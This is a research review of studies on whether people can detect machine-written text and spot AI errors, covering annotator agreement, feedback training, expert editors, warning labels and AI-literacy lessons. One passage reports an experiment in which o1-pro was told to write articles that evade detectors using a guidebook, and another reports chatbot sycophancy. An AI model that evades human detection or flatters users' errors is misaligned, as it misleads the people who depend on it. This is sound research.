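Marked spans are harder to score than judgments of whole answers. A paragraph contains no fixed number of error-free spans, so researchers cannot compute a false alarm rate or d′ without dividing the text into units. They usually treat one person's marks as the reference and compute F1 for another person's, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical marks. Recent F1 scores are low, even for people who were trained or passed a test.

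For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited crowd workers to find errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. The workers could see the data, so they needed no outside knowledge. They read a detailed tutorial with examples of each error type, then took a test on five texts. Only 50 of 230 passed, which required their marks to overlap with the researchers' own at an F1 above 0.5. The seven researchers who had marked the same set of texts averaged only 0.44 with one another, so workers may have had to agree with the researchers more closely than the researchers agreed among themselves. However, the five test texts were hand-picked and may have been clearer than the rest.

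The researchers then reviewed 108 marks made by workers who had passed. They judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct, 17 to have the wrong error type, 31 wrong, and 7 undecidable. If the marks with the wrong type still pointed to real problems, about two thirds of the marks would help someone who only wanted to find the errors. All these numbers are uncertain because agreement among the reviewers was low.

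Workers with less preparation did worse. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 crowd workers compare hotel descriptions with shorter advertisements that a language model had written from them, and mark anything in the advertisements that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. When two sets of workers marked the same texts, the F1 between them was 0.28 to 0.34, or 0.11 to 0.20 if the error type also had to match. Only 24% of workers passed the attention checks, which included a claim that a Dubai hotel had views of the Hudson River.

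Experts from the company reviewed 60 of the marks and found no real error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that workers marked a claim as unsupported whenever they could not quickly find it in a long description. If so, these workers flagged claims readily, and more so when checking took effort. The review also rated the harm each error might do to the business, which Scarecrow's severity scale does not measure. Only two of the 60 marks pointed to an error likely to lead to a demand for compensation or seriously damage the company's reputation.

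Annotators can also differ widely in how readily they mark a passage as faulty. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), three annotators marked spans of low-quality writing, averaging 5.9, 3.7 and 12.6 spans per news text. Their averages were much lower on texts from a question-answering dataset, but they ranked in the same order, and the strictest again marked about three times as many spans as the most lenient. This suggests that annotators have stable personal habits, which a list of definitions does not remove.

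Translation researchers have used error taxonomies for longer than most, and they still see similar disagreement. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared how people marked the same translations using a list of more than twenty error types. F1 between annotators was 0.51 when an overlap of even one character counted as a match. It was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor ones and close to zero for many rare types.

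Agreement on which passages contained no error was only 0.10. It was 0.47 for a different set of translations, where annotators rated severity but did not choose from the long list. The languages and texts also differed, so the gap is only suggestive, but a longer list gives readers more ways to find fault with sound text. Almaghout and colleagues call for clearer guidelines and better annotator training, but did not test whether either would help.

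### What a list of types leaves out

A list of error categories helps most when a fault is easy to see but readers might not think they should report it. In a study by Almaghout and colleagues, for example, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Annotators were instructed to score any translation into the wrong variety as zero. They did so consistently, and their agreement (alpha above 0.90) was far higher than for nearly every other language. The four language models in the study had the same instruction but still gave these translations high scores.

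But people who have just learned a list of errors may also find them too readily. In 2025, 23 postgraduate translation students in Milan attended two half-hour lessons, a week apart, on language models and the typical anomalies of machine-written text, such as redundancy, blandness and needless jargon. They then read excerpts from seven Italian short stories, rated how likely each was to be machine-written, and reported the anomalies they saw. Alberto Moravia had written one of the stories and ChatGPT the other six.

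Moravia's story averaged 5.2 on a scale where 10 meant certainly written by a machine, and four of the six ChatGPT stories seemed more human. Students reported seven of the eleven types of anomaly more often in Moravia's story than in any of ChatGPT's. Some mistook his old-fashioned words for needless jargon. One thought the job of level-crossing guard was made up, although it existed when the story was set.

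Two students clearly picked out Moravia, but only one excerpt in each set of seven was human, so about three students in a class of 23 would rate it the most human by guessing alone. The task was source detection and there was no untrained group, so the result does not show that the lessons caused the false alarms. It does show that students could know the list without knowing which of its items were evidence. The story that seemed most human, with an average of 3.0, came from a prompt telling ChatGPT to avoid most of the anomalies on the list.

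Omissions are a more serious gap for error detection. If a summary of a drug leaflet leaves out a dangerous interaction, every sentence in it may still be true, leaving no faulty passage to mark. Kasner and colleagues acknowledge that span marking suits omissions badly and recommend combining it with other methods. Faulty reasoning can go unmarked for a similar reason, since each step of an argument may look fine even though the conclusion does not follow. Scarecrow has no type for an invalid inference, and its nearest types, self-contradiction and incoherence, do not cover a plausible but invalid argument.

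Scarecrow has gaps partly because the researchers refined its list of error categories around what lay readers noticed in the output of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it is weakest on errors those readers missed. The list is also dated, because encyclopedic, commonsense and coherence errors were already becoming rarer as models grew. None of these studies gave the same texts to checkers with and without the list to test whether learning a list makes people worse at finding errors outside it.

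Adding a category for other errors may not do much by itself. The list of translation errors in the study by Almaghout and colleagues had one, and annotators' agreement on it was 0.02. Kamoi and colleagues instead had annotators first decide whether the response contained any error, including kinds that the four categories did not cover, and explain what was wrong. Annotators assigned categories afterwards, and an error that fitted none of them still counted.

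## Practice with feedback and long experience

In practice with immediate feedback, trainees judge a text and then learn the right answer. Unlike people who study the definitions in an error taxonomy before applying them, they have to work out for themselves which features to trust. Almost all the experiments with this method concern source detection, probably because it is easy to mark. Researchers know who wrote each text, but to mark a search for errors, they first need someone to identify the errors in every text.

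### Seventeen pairs of Czech texts

The best evidence that feedback works comes from *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), which tested 254 native Czech speakers, mostly university students and graduates, with an average age of 24. The texts came from a collection that ranges from blogs and fiction to transcribed speech. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text and told it to continue in the same manner. They then cut the machine's continuation and the real one to about 100 words each, which produced 672 pairs on matching topics.

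Participants saw two texts side by side and said which was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Each judged 17 randomly chosen pairs, plus three that checked attention. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the correct labels and their success rate so far after every answer, while the other learned its results only at the end. Neither group received advice about what to look for.

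The group with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time (confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%) and the group without it 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%), where guessing would give 50%. The intervals do not overlap. Extra suspicion cannot explain the gain, because exactly one text in each pair was machine-generated, and readers who distrusted both still had to pick one. The usual conversion for a choice between two items, d′ = √2 × z(accuracy), gives about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. The difference of 0.36 is somewhat larger than the estimated 0.25 that Clark and colleagues' trainees gained from three explained practice texts, though the languages, models and tasks all differ.

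Only the group with feedback improved during the session. Its odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair. If the group reached its average accuracy midway through the session, it was right roughly 55% of the time on the first pair and 74% on the last (plausible range 70% to 78%). These are estimates from the published slope, and results vary a lot from pair to pair, but the 55% matches the other group's average, as expected if both groups started with the same ability.

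Seeing a score after every answer may also make people try harder, and the experiment cannot fully separate effort from learning. Extra effort alone would probably have had its effect early instead of producing a growing one, and it would not obviously explain why the two groups came to rely on different cues.

### How feedback removes a false belief

Participants in both groups found the machine's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, and they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, an earlier version of the same study, reports that without feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when participants found the human text easier to read as when they found the machine's text easier.

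Someone who always assumed that the more readable text was human would have been right only about 30% of the time. This may be why several people in the group without feedback scored far below chance, which is hard to do by guessing. With feedback, someone using this rule would have seen it fail in about 12 of 17 pairs. No participant in the feedback group was consistently wrong in this way.

The feedback weakened trainees' belief that the more readable text was human, but did not reverse it. Their odds of a correct answer were still 3.4 times as high when the human text was the more readable one. Trainees who always called the harder text human would have scored about 70%, which is better than the trained group's average. Much of the gain may therefore have come from trusting a bad rule less, and it is unclear whether people found a good one to replace it.

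The results on style are consistent with this. The researchers measured how far each machine text differed from its human counterpart on eight dimensions of style. Without feedback, four of the eight affected accuracy. People did better when the machine's text was more static, more formal and prepared, more tightly connected, or spread over more topics, which suggests that they expected machines to write that way and misjudged texts that did not fit. With feedback, only one dimension still affected accuracy (p = 0.044), and one such result in eight tests could easily be chance.

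Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups, 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. But without feedback, people were wrong more often when they were more confident, and they were right less than half the time when they chose 7, the highest rating. With feedback, ratings of 5 and above went with higher accuracy, although that link fell just short of significance in the full statistical model (p = 0.086). At the least, high confidence no longer went with more errors. Clark and colleagues' short training, by contrast, had raised confidence more than accuracy.

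Feedback has not always improved detection. Milička and colleagues note that Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found no improvement from immediate feedback in a 2023 study of job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the 4,600 participants in that study's six experiments were right 50% to 52% of the time. The 2023 study describes the form of its feedback only briefly, so the reason for the failure is uncertain. Short, conventional self-descriptions may contain few reliable clues to learn from. Comparing two texts is also easier than judging one alone, and the Czech participants always had two to compare.

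### Finding the sentence where the machine takes over

An older study, *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023), gave people much more practice on a harder task. In it, 241 students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania played an online game. Each passage began with a sentence written by a person, and further sentences appeared one at a time, up to ten in all. At some point a language model might take over and write the rest. After each sentence, the player either continued or declared that the machine had started. The game then revealed who or what had written each sentence.

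Players earned 5 points for naming the exact sentence where the machine text began, 4 for being one sentence late, 3 for two, and so on. They earned nothing for guessing too early. They also gave a reason, either their own or one from a menu that included bad grammar, repetition, irrelevance and breaches of common sense. Most of the machine text came from versions of GPT-2, which made many visible mistakes by today's standards.

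Across 21,646 rounds, players named the exact sentence 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 10% and 1.31 points by chance. The researchers also included rounds in which the passage jumped to an unrelated news article, which they expected players to find trivial. Players averaged only 2.75 of a possible 5 points on those rounds, so inattention probably lowered scores throughout.

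The researchers compared two sections of the course. Students in one received only basic instructions and a fixed two points of extra credit for playing for 30 minutes. Students in the other earned credit in proportion to their score and received a detailed guide to spotting machine text, with a list of error types, annotated examples and common pitfalls. Scores in the second section rose with practice (a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and score), while scores in the first did not (−0.06).

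Both sections saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone was not enough for the first section to improve. The second section's improvement can't be attributed to any one cause, because its students had the guide, had a reason to care about their score, and played about three times as many rounds (148 on average, against 46). In the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, but the relationship was very weak, and more motivated students may have been more likely to read it.

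Some of the improvement may also have come from learning the scoring rules. A player who ignored the text and always chose the sixth sentence, or any later one, would average about 1.5 points, compared with 1.3 for random guesses. Some students discovered this, and the researchers removed every run of five or more identical guesses, which affected 61 players. Players who had only drifted towards later guesses would have stayed in the data. Choosing later sentences could add about 0.2 points, roughly the difference between the two sections' averages (2.13 and 1.97).

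Players' scores differed widely. Among those who completed at least 20 rounds, some averaged more than 3.8 points, and these players' scores varied less from round to round. Agreement between players was weak overall (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25) but higher among the top tenth (0.40), who seem to have noticed the same things.

The menu of reasons is the part of the game most relevant to error detection. Players averaged about 2.5 points when they said a sentence broke common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier sentence, compared with 1.8 when they cited grammar. Recipes had the most common-sense errors to catch, because the ingredients came first and the steps had to follow a sensible order, such as cracking eggs before whisking them. Finding a mistake in the content was the best way for these players to identify machine-generated text, because GPT-2's mistakes were plain to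 any attentive reader.

### Five readers who misjudged one article in 300

Some people may acquire the skill through their work. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked freelancers to judge whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers also rated their confidence, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph of explanation. They received no training and never learned which answers were right.

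The researchers identified five "expert" readers and took their majority vote, which was wrong about one article in 300. Of the automatic detectors they tried, only Pangram, a commercial product, did about as well.

The articles came in five batches of 60, with 30 machine-written articles in each. For one batch, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles sentence by sentence. For the last, they turned the experts' clues into a guidebook and told OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer reasoning model, to write articles that a reader using the guidebook would not detect. The table shows how many machine-written articles each expert recognised in each batch, and how many human-written articles each expert wrongly called machine-written across all five.

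| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to evade | Human articles wrongly flagged (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 27 | 10 |
| 2 | 29 | 24 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 18 |
| 3 | 26 | 30 | 28 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 27 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| 5 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 2 |

Individually, the five misjudged between 12 and 64 of the 300 articles. That is still far better than the other readers did in any of these experiments, but the individual results are a better guide than the group's vote to how one person checking text alone would do. The vote did so well partly because the five noticed different things. For example, only one of them paid attention to the names of the people quoted, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained someone named Emily or Sarah.

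Experience can go out of date, as it did for Expert 3, who treated contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author. This rule worked until o1-pro, which uses such language freely. The reader then went from recognising five machine articles in one batch to none in the next. Nobody told Expert 3 the answers, so the reader had no reason to drop the rule, much like the Czech participants who kept choosing the more readable text.

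### Experience or selection

The paper's title attributes the skill to frequent use of ChatGPT for writing, but the way the researchers found the five readers makes that hard to establish. They began with five people of mixed backgrounds. Four did little better than chance, recognising 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagging about 52% of the human ones, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, was nearly perfect.

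The researchers then recruited ten more people like the successful reader. All were native English speakers who worked as writers or editors, used language models often and had edited their output. Each first judged five articles that at least three of the original five readers had misjudged, and needed four right answers to continue. Five people passed. They then judged the rest of the first batch and had to reach 90% over all 60 articles. Four did, so six of the ten people with the recommended experience did not qualify.

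A score of 54 out of 60 is very unlikely by guessing, so the readers who passed did not just get lucky. But their results on the first batch partly reflect selection, because the researchers chose them for doing well on it. The four later batches are better evidence, and most of the experts still did well on them.

Overall, 5 of the 11 people who used language models for writing became experts, and none of the 4 others did. If experience made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would arise about 15% of the time. The comparison may understate the effect of experience, because five of the six users who failed did so on a handful of unusually hard articles and might have done moderately well on the whole batch. It may also overstate the effect, because the researchers based their hypothesis on the first successful reader and then counted that reader as evidence for it.

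How often people used the models mattered less than the title suggests. Three of the five experts used them weekly, not daily, while one of the four readers who scored near chance used them daily and worked in finance. Milička and colleagues asked all 254 of their participants how often they used AI, and frequency of use did not predict accuracy in either group. Their question covered every kind of use, though, and people who edit machine drafts for a living may learn things that people who ask a chatbot for recipes do not. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* nevertheless summarises the finding about the five experts as one about people who use language models daily for writing, and does not mention the screening.

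Practice and differences between people probably both matter. An editor who works on machine drafts knows where each one came from, so every draft is a labelled example, and years of this work amount to long practice with feedback. Some people evidently learn much more from it than others. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to take people at random, have half of them edit machine text for some months, and then test everyone. Russell and colleagues believe explicit training would make readers even more robust, but they did not test that either.

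### A thousand readers at chance

Ordinary news readers did much worse. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues asked 1,054 participants to rate texts on an authorship scale. Their ratings of machine-written and human-written texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Texts from each of the six models received an average rating between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the midpoint.

These participants were not screened and had no financial incentive to be careful, so the result does not conflict with the success of five selected editors. It does show that people learn little from everyday exposure to machine-written text.

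The study is weaker than its size suggests. About 98% of the available texts were machine-written. If the 2,318 judgements had the same mix, only about 46 concerned human writing, so the study would probably miss a real difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The reported counts are also inconsistent. Every participant supposedly judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgements, but 2,318 is only about two each.

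Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30. Tired readers increasingly called everything fake, so their threshold for calling a text fake fell along with their accuracy. Three quarters of the participants had stopped by the 22nd text, so the decline is based on a minority who may have differed from those who left.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, measured the decline among 504 people from the same platform. Accuracy at telling fake news from real fell from 71.2% on the first ten texts to 60.9% on the 21st to 30th, while accuracy at judging authorship stayed near 56%. They call the trend exploratory because their analysis did not follow individuals from start to finish. If the trend holds up, checking a text's claims is more tiring than judging who wrote it, and error detection would suffer first in a long session.

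The early rise is no stronger as evidence of learning. In an earlier paper from the platform, Loth and colleagues interpreted a drift in authorship ratings towards "human-written" as a sign that people were improving with exposure. But a shift in the average rating cannot show whether people got better at telling human-written from machine-generated text.

Fatigue probably limits how much people can usefully practice in one sitting rather than in total. The Pennsylvania students who improved played 148 rounds on average, for course credit, and didn't have to finish in one sitting. They also scored higher on rounds where they took more time. On the news platform, people who spent more than 34 seconds on a text were right about authorship 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for quicker answers, and right about truth 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3%.

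### Style and truth

Most of these trainees learned, at best, to recognise how a machine writes. In the Czech experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that the text "does not need to be factually correct". Participants had about 100 words and nothing to check them against, so the feedback could reward attention to style or coherence, but hardly the checking of claims. Russell and colleagues found that their experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of explanations, sentence structure in 36% and grammar in 25%. The study did not examine factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important clue for these readers.

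A chatbot uses the same stock words and tidy sentences in its right and wrong answers, so users cannot tell from these features which answers to doubt.

Some clues that a machine wrote a text also point to errors. The experts often suspected quotations that sounded too formal or too much like the surrounding prose, and such quotations may well be invented. An editor who notices these signs would know which quotations to look up first. The reasons that earned the most points in the Pennsylvania game were also real faults in the text. Neither study counted how many errors its readers found, so the extent of the overlap is unknown.

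In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, 99 Polish students each read one dialogue about exercise and mental health, which was either accurate or pseudoscientific to one of two degrees. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire on awareness of the limits of their health knowledge found the pseudoscience less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46 for the two false versions). They rated the accurate dialogue much as others did, and were no better at recognising that an AI had been involved. With 33 students and a single text in each group, the difference between the accurate and false versions is only suggestive, and the study measured a trait, not the effect of training.

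Loth and colleagues proposed generating texts with deliberate flaws of logic, such as contradictions or events in an impossible order, and measuring whether people find these more easily than flaws of style. This would show whether training should concentrate on reasoning, but they reported no results from such a test. A version with feedback would tell trainees after each text where the flaw was, or that there was none.

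People who use a chatbot every day usually don't find out which errors they missed. An editor knows which drafts came from a machine, but an error the editor misses stays in the text, and usually nobody reports it. Long experience can therefore make people better at recognizing machine prose while teaching them very little about which statements to doubt. The exception would be people who later find out that an answer was wrong, as programmers do when their code fails.

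It is also uncertain how long a trained skill lasts. Milička and colleagues measured accuracy only during the session, while participants were still receiving feedback, and Loth and colleagues did not follow their participants over weeks or months. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) offers a small hint. Middle-school pupils tried to identify the AI players in a live group game, and the odds of a correct vote were about 1.5 times as high on the second day as on the first. That result rests on 215 votes, and the pupils could question and provoke the machine, which a reader of a finished text cannot do.

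## General lessons and warnings about AI mistakes

Some training teaches people how language models work or why they make things up, but gives them no practice before they judge answers. These lessons are inexpensive and in principle apply to any model and subject. But they do not show people which answer is wrong, so they may only make people more suspicious.

In most experiments on these lessons, people see a task with the AI's answer and either accept or reject it. Rejecting an answer counts as flagging it, so the under-reliance rate is the false alarm rate, and the over-reliance rate is 100% minus the catch rate.

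### Warnings of a sentence or two

The lightest form of training is a warning label. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested one on 419 people in the United States. They had GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, answer 54 general questions correctly and write two false versions of each answer, one with a minor falsehood and one with a major one. For a question about the colour of the sun seen from space, the minor falsehood was pale violet and the major one was neon green, presented as a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind. For about half the participants, every answer carried the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

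People who saw the label recognised 31.8% of the minor falsehoods and 57.4% of the major ones, compared with 25.3% and 48.4% for people who did not see it. Both groups gave the true answers an average rating of 4.0 out of 5. If the false alarm rate was also the same, d′ rose by about 0.2. That is close to the gain of 0.25 estimated for Clark and colleagues' three annotated examples, though the tasks differ. The label gave no information about the sun, so it probably led people to act on doubts they already had. They still missed about two thirds of the minor falsehoods, and they liked and shared false answers as often as people who did not see the label.

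Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, show how fragile such effects can be. Participants in their three experiments sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same narrow majority. People who did the task without the AI got only 4% of those ten samples wrong.

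In one experiment, 198 people read either that AI can reduce human error or the same sentence followed by a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The warned group followed the wrong advice about 17% of the time and the other group about 30%. Both groups made about 6% errors on equally close samples where the AI was right, so the warning did not appear to increase errors there. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 243 people, the rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had read the warning repeated the AI's mistake less often (15% against 24%), but this difference was not significant either.

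The wording may matter too. In the remaining experiment, students followed bad advice 13% of the time if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% of the time if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% of the time if they had read neither. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate, but the difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance.

The students who received no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates. They knew roughly how often it failed and still followed it more than the others did. This is a problem for any lesson that consists mainly of telling people that AI makes mistakes, because many already know that.

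### Urging people to distrust

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) warned all participants about AI errors and urged some to be sceptical. The 131 German-speaking participants sorted images, either geometric shapes of two types or real and computer-generated pictures, once alone and once with advice from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Everyone read that the AI was good but could make errors. One group also read that its errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious.

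| | Urged to distrust | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Right advice rejected | 14.9% | 14.1% |

These rates give a d′ of about 1.2 for both groups, so the instruction changed almost nothing. Sceptical participants gained slightly less from correct advice, but the overall difference was tiny, and its direction varied across the study's four experiments. This suggests that urging distrust did not help. TRR 318, the research centre at Paderborn University that ran the study, slightly overstated the evidence when it announced that calls for scepticism tend to worsen performance.

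Because the neutral group had also read that the AI could make errors, the study tested only the effect of the extra urging. Participants noticed when the advice got worse, and their trust fell and stayed low. But once the AI's advice improved again, they performed as well with it as they had at the start. Those who trusted the AI more gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice. *The Decision to Verify* found the same pattern.

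Timing could explain some of the disagreement between these experiments. Nahar and colleagues put their warning on every answer, while Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, before the task. Peters and Scharlau mention two chatbot experiments that fit this idea. A disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance in a study by Bo and colleagues, while one shown only beforehand did not change attitudes in a study by Metzger and colleagues. But the tasks also differed, and none of these experiments compared the two timings directly.

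### Four minutes of reading

A written lesson can explain why models fail. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. They randomly assigned students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths or the same introduction followed by the lesson. The lesson explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word and why its confident tone makes errors hard to notice. Screenshots showed it failing at simple logic and describing a statesman as an Olympic wrestler. The lesson also covered how to write a good prompt, and it advised students to ask the same question several times, ask for step-by-step reasoning and check facts elsewhere. Students spent 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction alone.

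Everyone then worked through eight maths puzzles from a competition for seventh- and eighth-graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o, and four of the eight solutions were wrong. Students could either use ChatGPT's answer or choose from four others.

| | Lesson (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
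| d′ (estimated from these rates) | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Across both groups, students accepted wrong advice 52.1% of the time. The lesson group accepted it slightly less often, but that difference could easily be chance (the plausible range runs from 27 points lower to 13 points higher). The lesson group also rejected right answers more often, and that difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025). It made the right decision on about 57% of the puzzles, compared with about 63% for the control group. The drop in d′ is only about one standard error, so the students may not have lost any skill, but there is stronger evidence that their threshold for rejecting advice was lower.

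Some of the mistakes were easy to see in ChatGPT's working. One puzzle gave the ages of four people as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but the solution assigned someone age 6. Of the 36 students, 21 still accepted the solution. Another solution had an object weighing −200 grams, and 19 students accepted it.

A rejection also does not show that the student found the error. Students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the correct answer 22 times, or 32%, while guessing among the four remaining options would give 25%. Most of these rejections therefore probably reflected a vague doubt, or an attempt at the puzzle that also went wrong. They count as catches in the table above, so even the modest catch rates overstate how often students knew what was wrong.

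The lesson's content may explain why students became more suspicious without becoming more accurate. It listed mathematical and logical reasoning among ChatGPT's weaknesses, and all eight puzzles tested these skills. Students therefore had the same reason to doubt every answer and no way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A tutorial on a particular model could at least list the kinds of puzzle that model tends to get wrong.

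General aversion to ChatGPT could still explain Puppart and Aru's result. They doubt this because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance, but over-reliance may well have fallen. With only 36 students, the plausible range includes a drop as large as the 18-point rise in rejections of correct answers.

They also attribute some of the over-reliance to fast thinking, since students who took longer over a wrong solution were less likely to accept it. But students who took longer over a right solution were more likely to reject it, so slower students seem to have rejected more solutions, whether right or wrong. Either way, the lesson did not slow students down.

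The rise in under-reliance is less certain than its p-value suggests, for two reasons. Three quarters of the rejections of right answers came from two of the four puzzles, so other puzzles might have given a different result. The researchers also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson but mention no such exclusions for the control text, so the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

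Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which would mean that people's judgement had improved. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a real chatbot differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments.

### Two hours in a French middle school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a longer lesson. Of the 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 in the study, 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models produce text, why they invent facts and why they tend to agree with the user. Pupils also practised giving the chatbot the context it needs, asking for step-by-step explanations, asking follow-up questions, and checking whether an answer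 is plausible and consistent.

Two days later, all the pupils did six science exercises with a live chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each exercise sheet suggested a prompt. Half of the prompts were well specified, and the other half left out information the chatbot needed. The pupils did not know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, judge whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and ask more questions before writing a final answer in their own words.

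Workshop pupils used 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. The workshop pupils' final answers averaged 11.38 points out of 20 and the control group's averaged 10.29, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.040).

It is much less clear that the workshop pupils became better at spotting wrong answers. Pupils in both groups judged the chatbot's answers more accurately after well-specified prompts than after vague ones, and this advantage was larger among workshop pupils (p = 0.012). But the advantage could also grow if pupils became better only at recognising good answers. The researchers grouped the judgements by type of prompt and did not report right and wrong answers separately, so the results don't show how often pupils caught wrong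 answers or mistook right ones for wrong.

The researchers did calculate a d′, but it measured how well pupils told well-specified prompts from vague ones. It was 0.53 for workshop pupils and 0.28 for the others, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). They suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils what to do once they had noticed a problem. In the workshop group, answers given after a follow-up question scored about 5 points higher, but there was no such benefit in the control group. Pupils chose when to ask, so the more capable or motivated ones may account for part of that difference.

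The groups may also have differed from the start. Class timetables, not chance, determined who attended the workshop, and the researchers did not measure pupils' ability in science beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because the school year ended. If these were the less committed pupils, the workshop group would have scored higher even without learning anything. The gap between the groups was only about one point, so either problem could matter.

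Training in prompting can also improve a chatbot's output without improving the person's ability to check it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. Sixty people ranked items by their value for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after training in prompting. After the training, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but errors already in the conversation still spread.

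### Why the two lessons gave different results

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 36 students aged about 18 | 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 |
| Assignment | Random | By class timetable |
| Lesson | Text, about 4 minutes | Workshop, 2 hours |
| Practice | None | Guided practice and discussion |
| Test | Maths puzzles, straight afterwards | Science exercises, two days later |
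| Chatbot | Screenshots of finished answers | Live, with follow-up questions |
| Outcome | More right advice rejected, no clear change on wrong advice | More follow-up questions, slightly better final answers |

The most important difference is probably what the researchers measured. Puppart and Aru scored students' decisions about fixed answers, so students could do well only by telling right answers from wrong ones. In the French study, pupils could also do well by getting a better answer from the chatbot. A pupil who always asked a second question might score higher without noticing an error. The two results are therefore compatible, since a general lesson could improve how people use a chatbot without much changing their ability to find its mistakes.

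Pupils in the French test could also apply what they had learned, because they were using a live chatbot. A pupil who doubted an answer could ask another question, which does little harm if the answer was right. The Estonian lesson recommended asking again and asking for the reasoning, but students in that test saw only a screenshot and could do neither, so they could act on their new doubts only by rejecting the answer. This may be why caution helped in the French test and did harm in the Estonian one.

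Length and practice probably matter too, but this comparison cannot separate their effects from each other or from the effect of the test. Two hours is 30 times as long as four minutes, but much shorter than the 20-hour course that some physicians have taken before checking AI advice. The French workshop also included practice in evaluating answers. If that practice produced the gain, the result is weak evidence that explanations alone help.

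The subject matter may have made errors easier to find in the French study. A student more or less has to solve a competition puzzle to check an answer to it, unless the working contains an obvious slip. The French pupils had the whole exercise on paper, so they could see when the chatbot's answer ignored information on the sheet.

Age is a weaker explanation, since one would expect 18-year-olds to get more out of a text about AI than 13-year-olds. The older students may have had less left to learn. Those who read the lesson felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, which Puppart and Aru suggest they may have known already. Knowing that the machine makes mistakes did not help them find the mistakes, as was also true of the students in Vicente and Matute's experiment who guessed the error rate without being told it.

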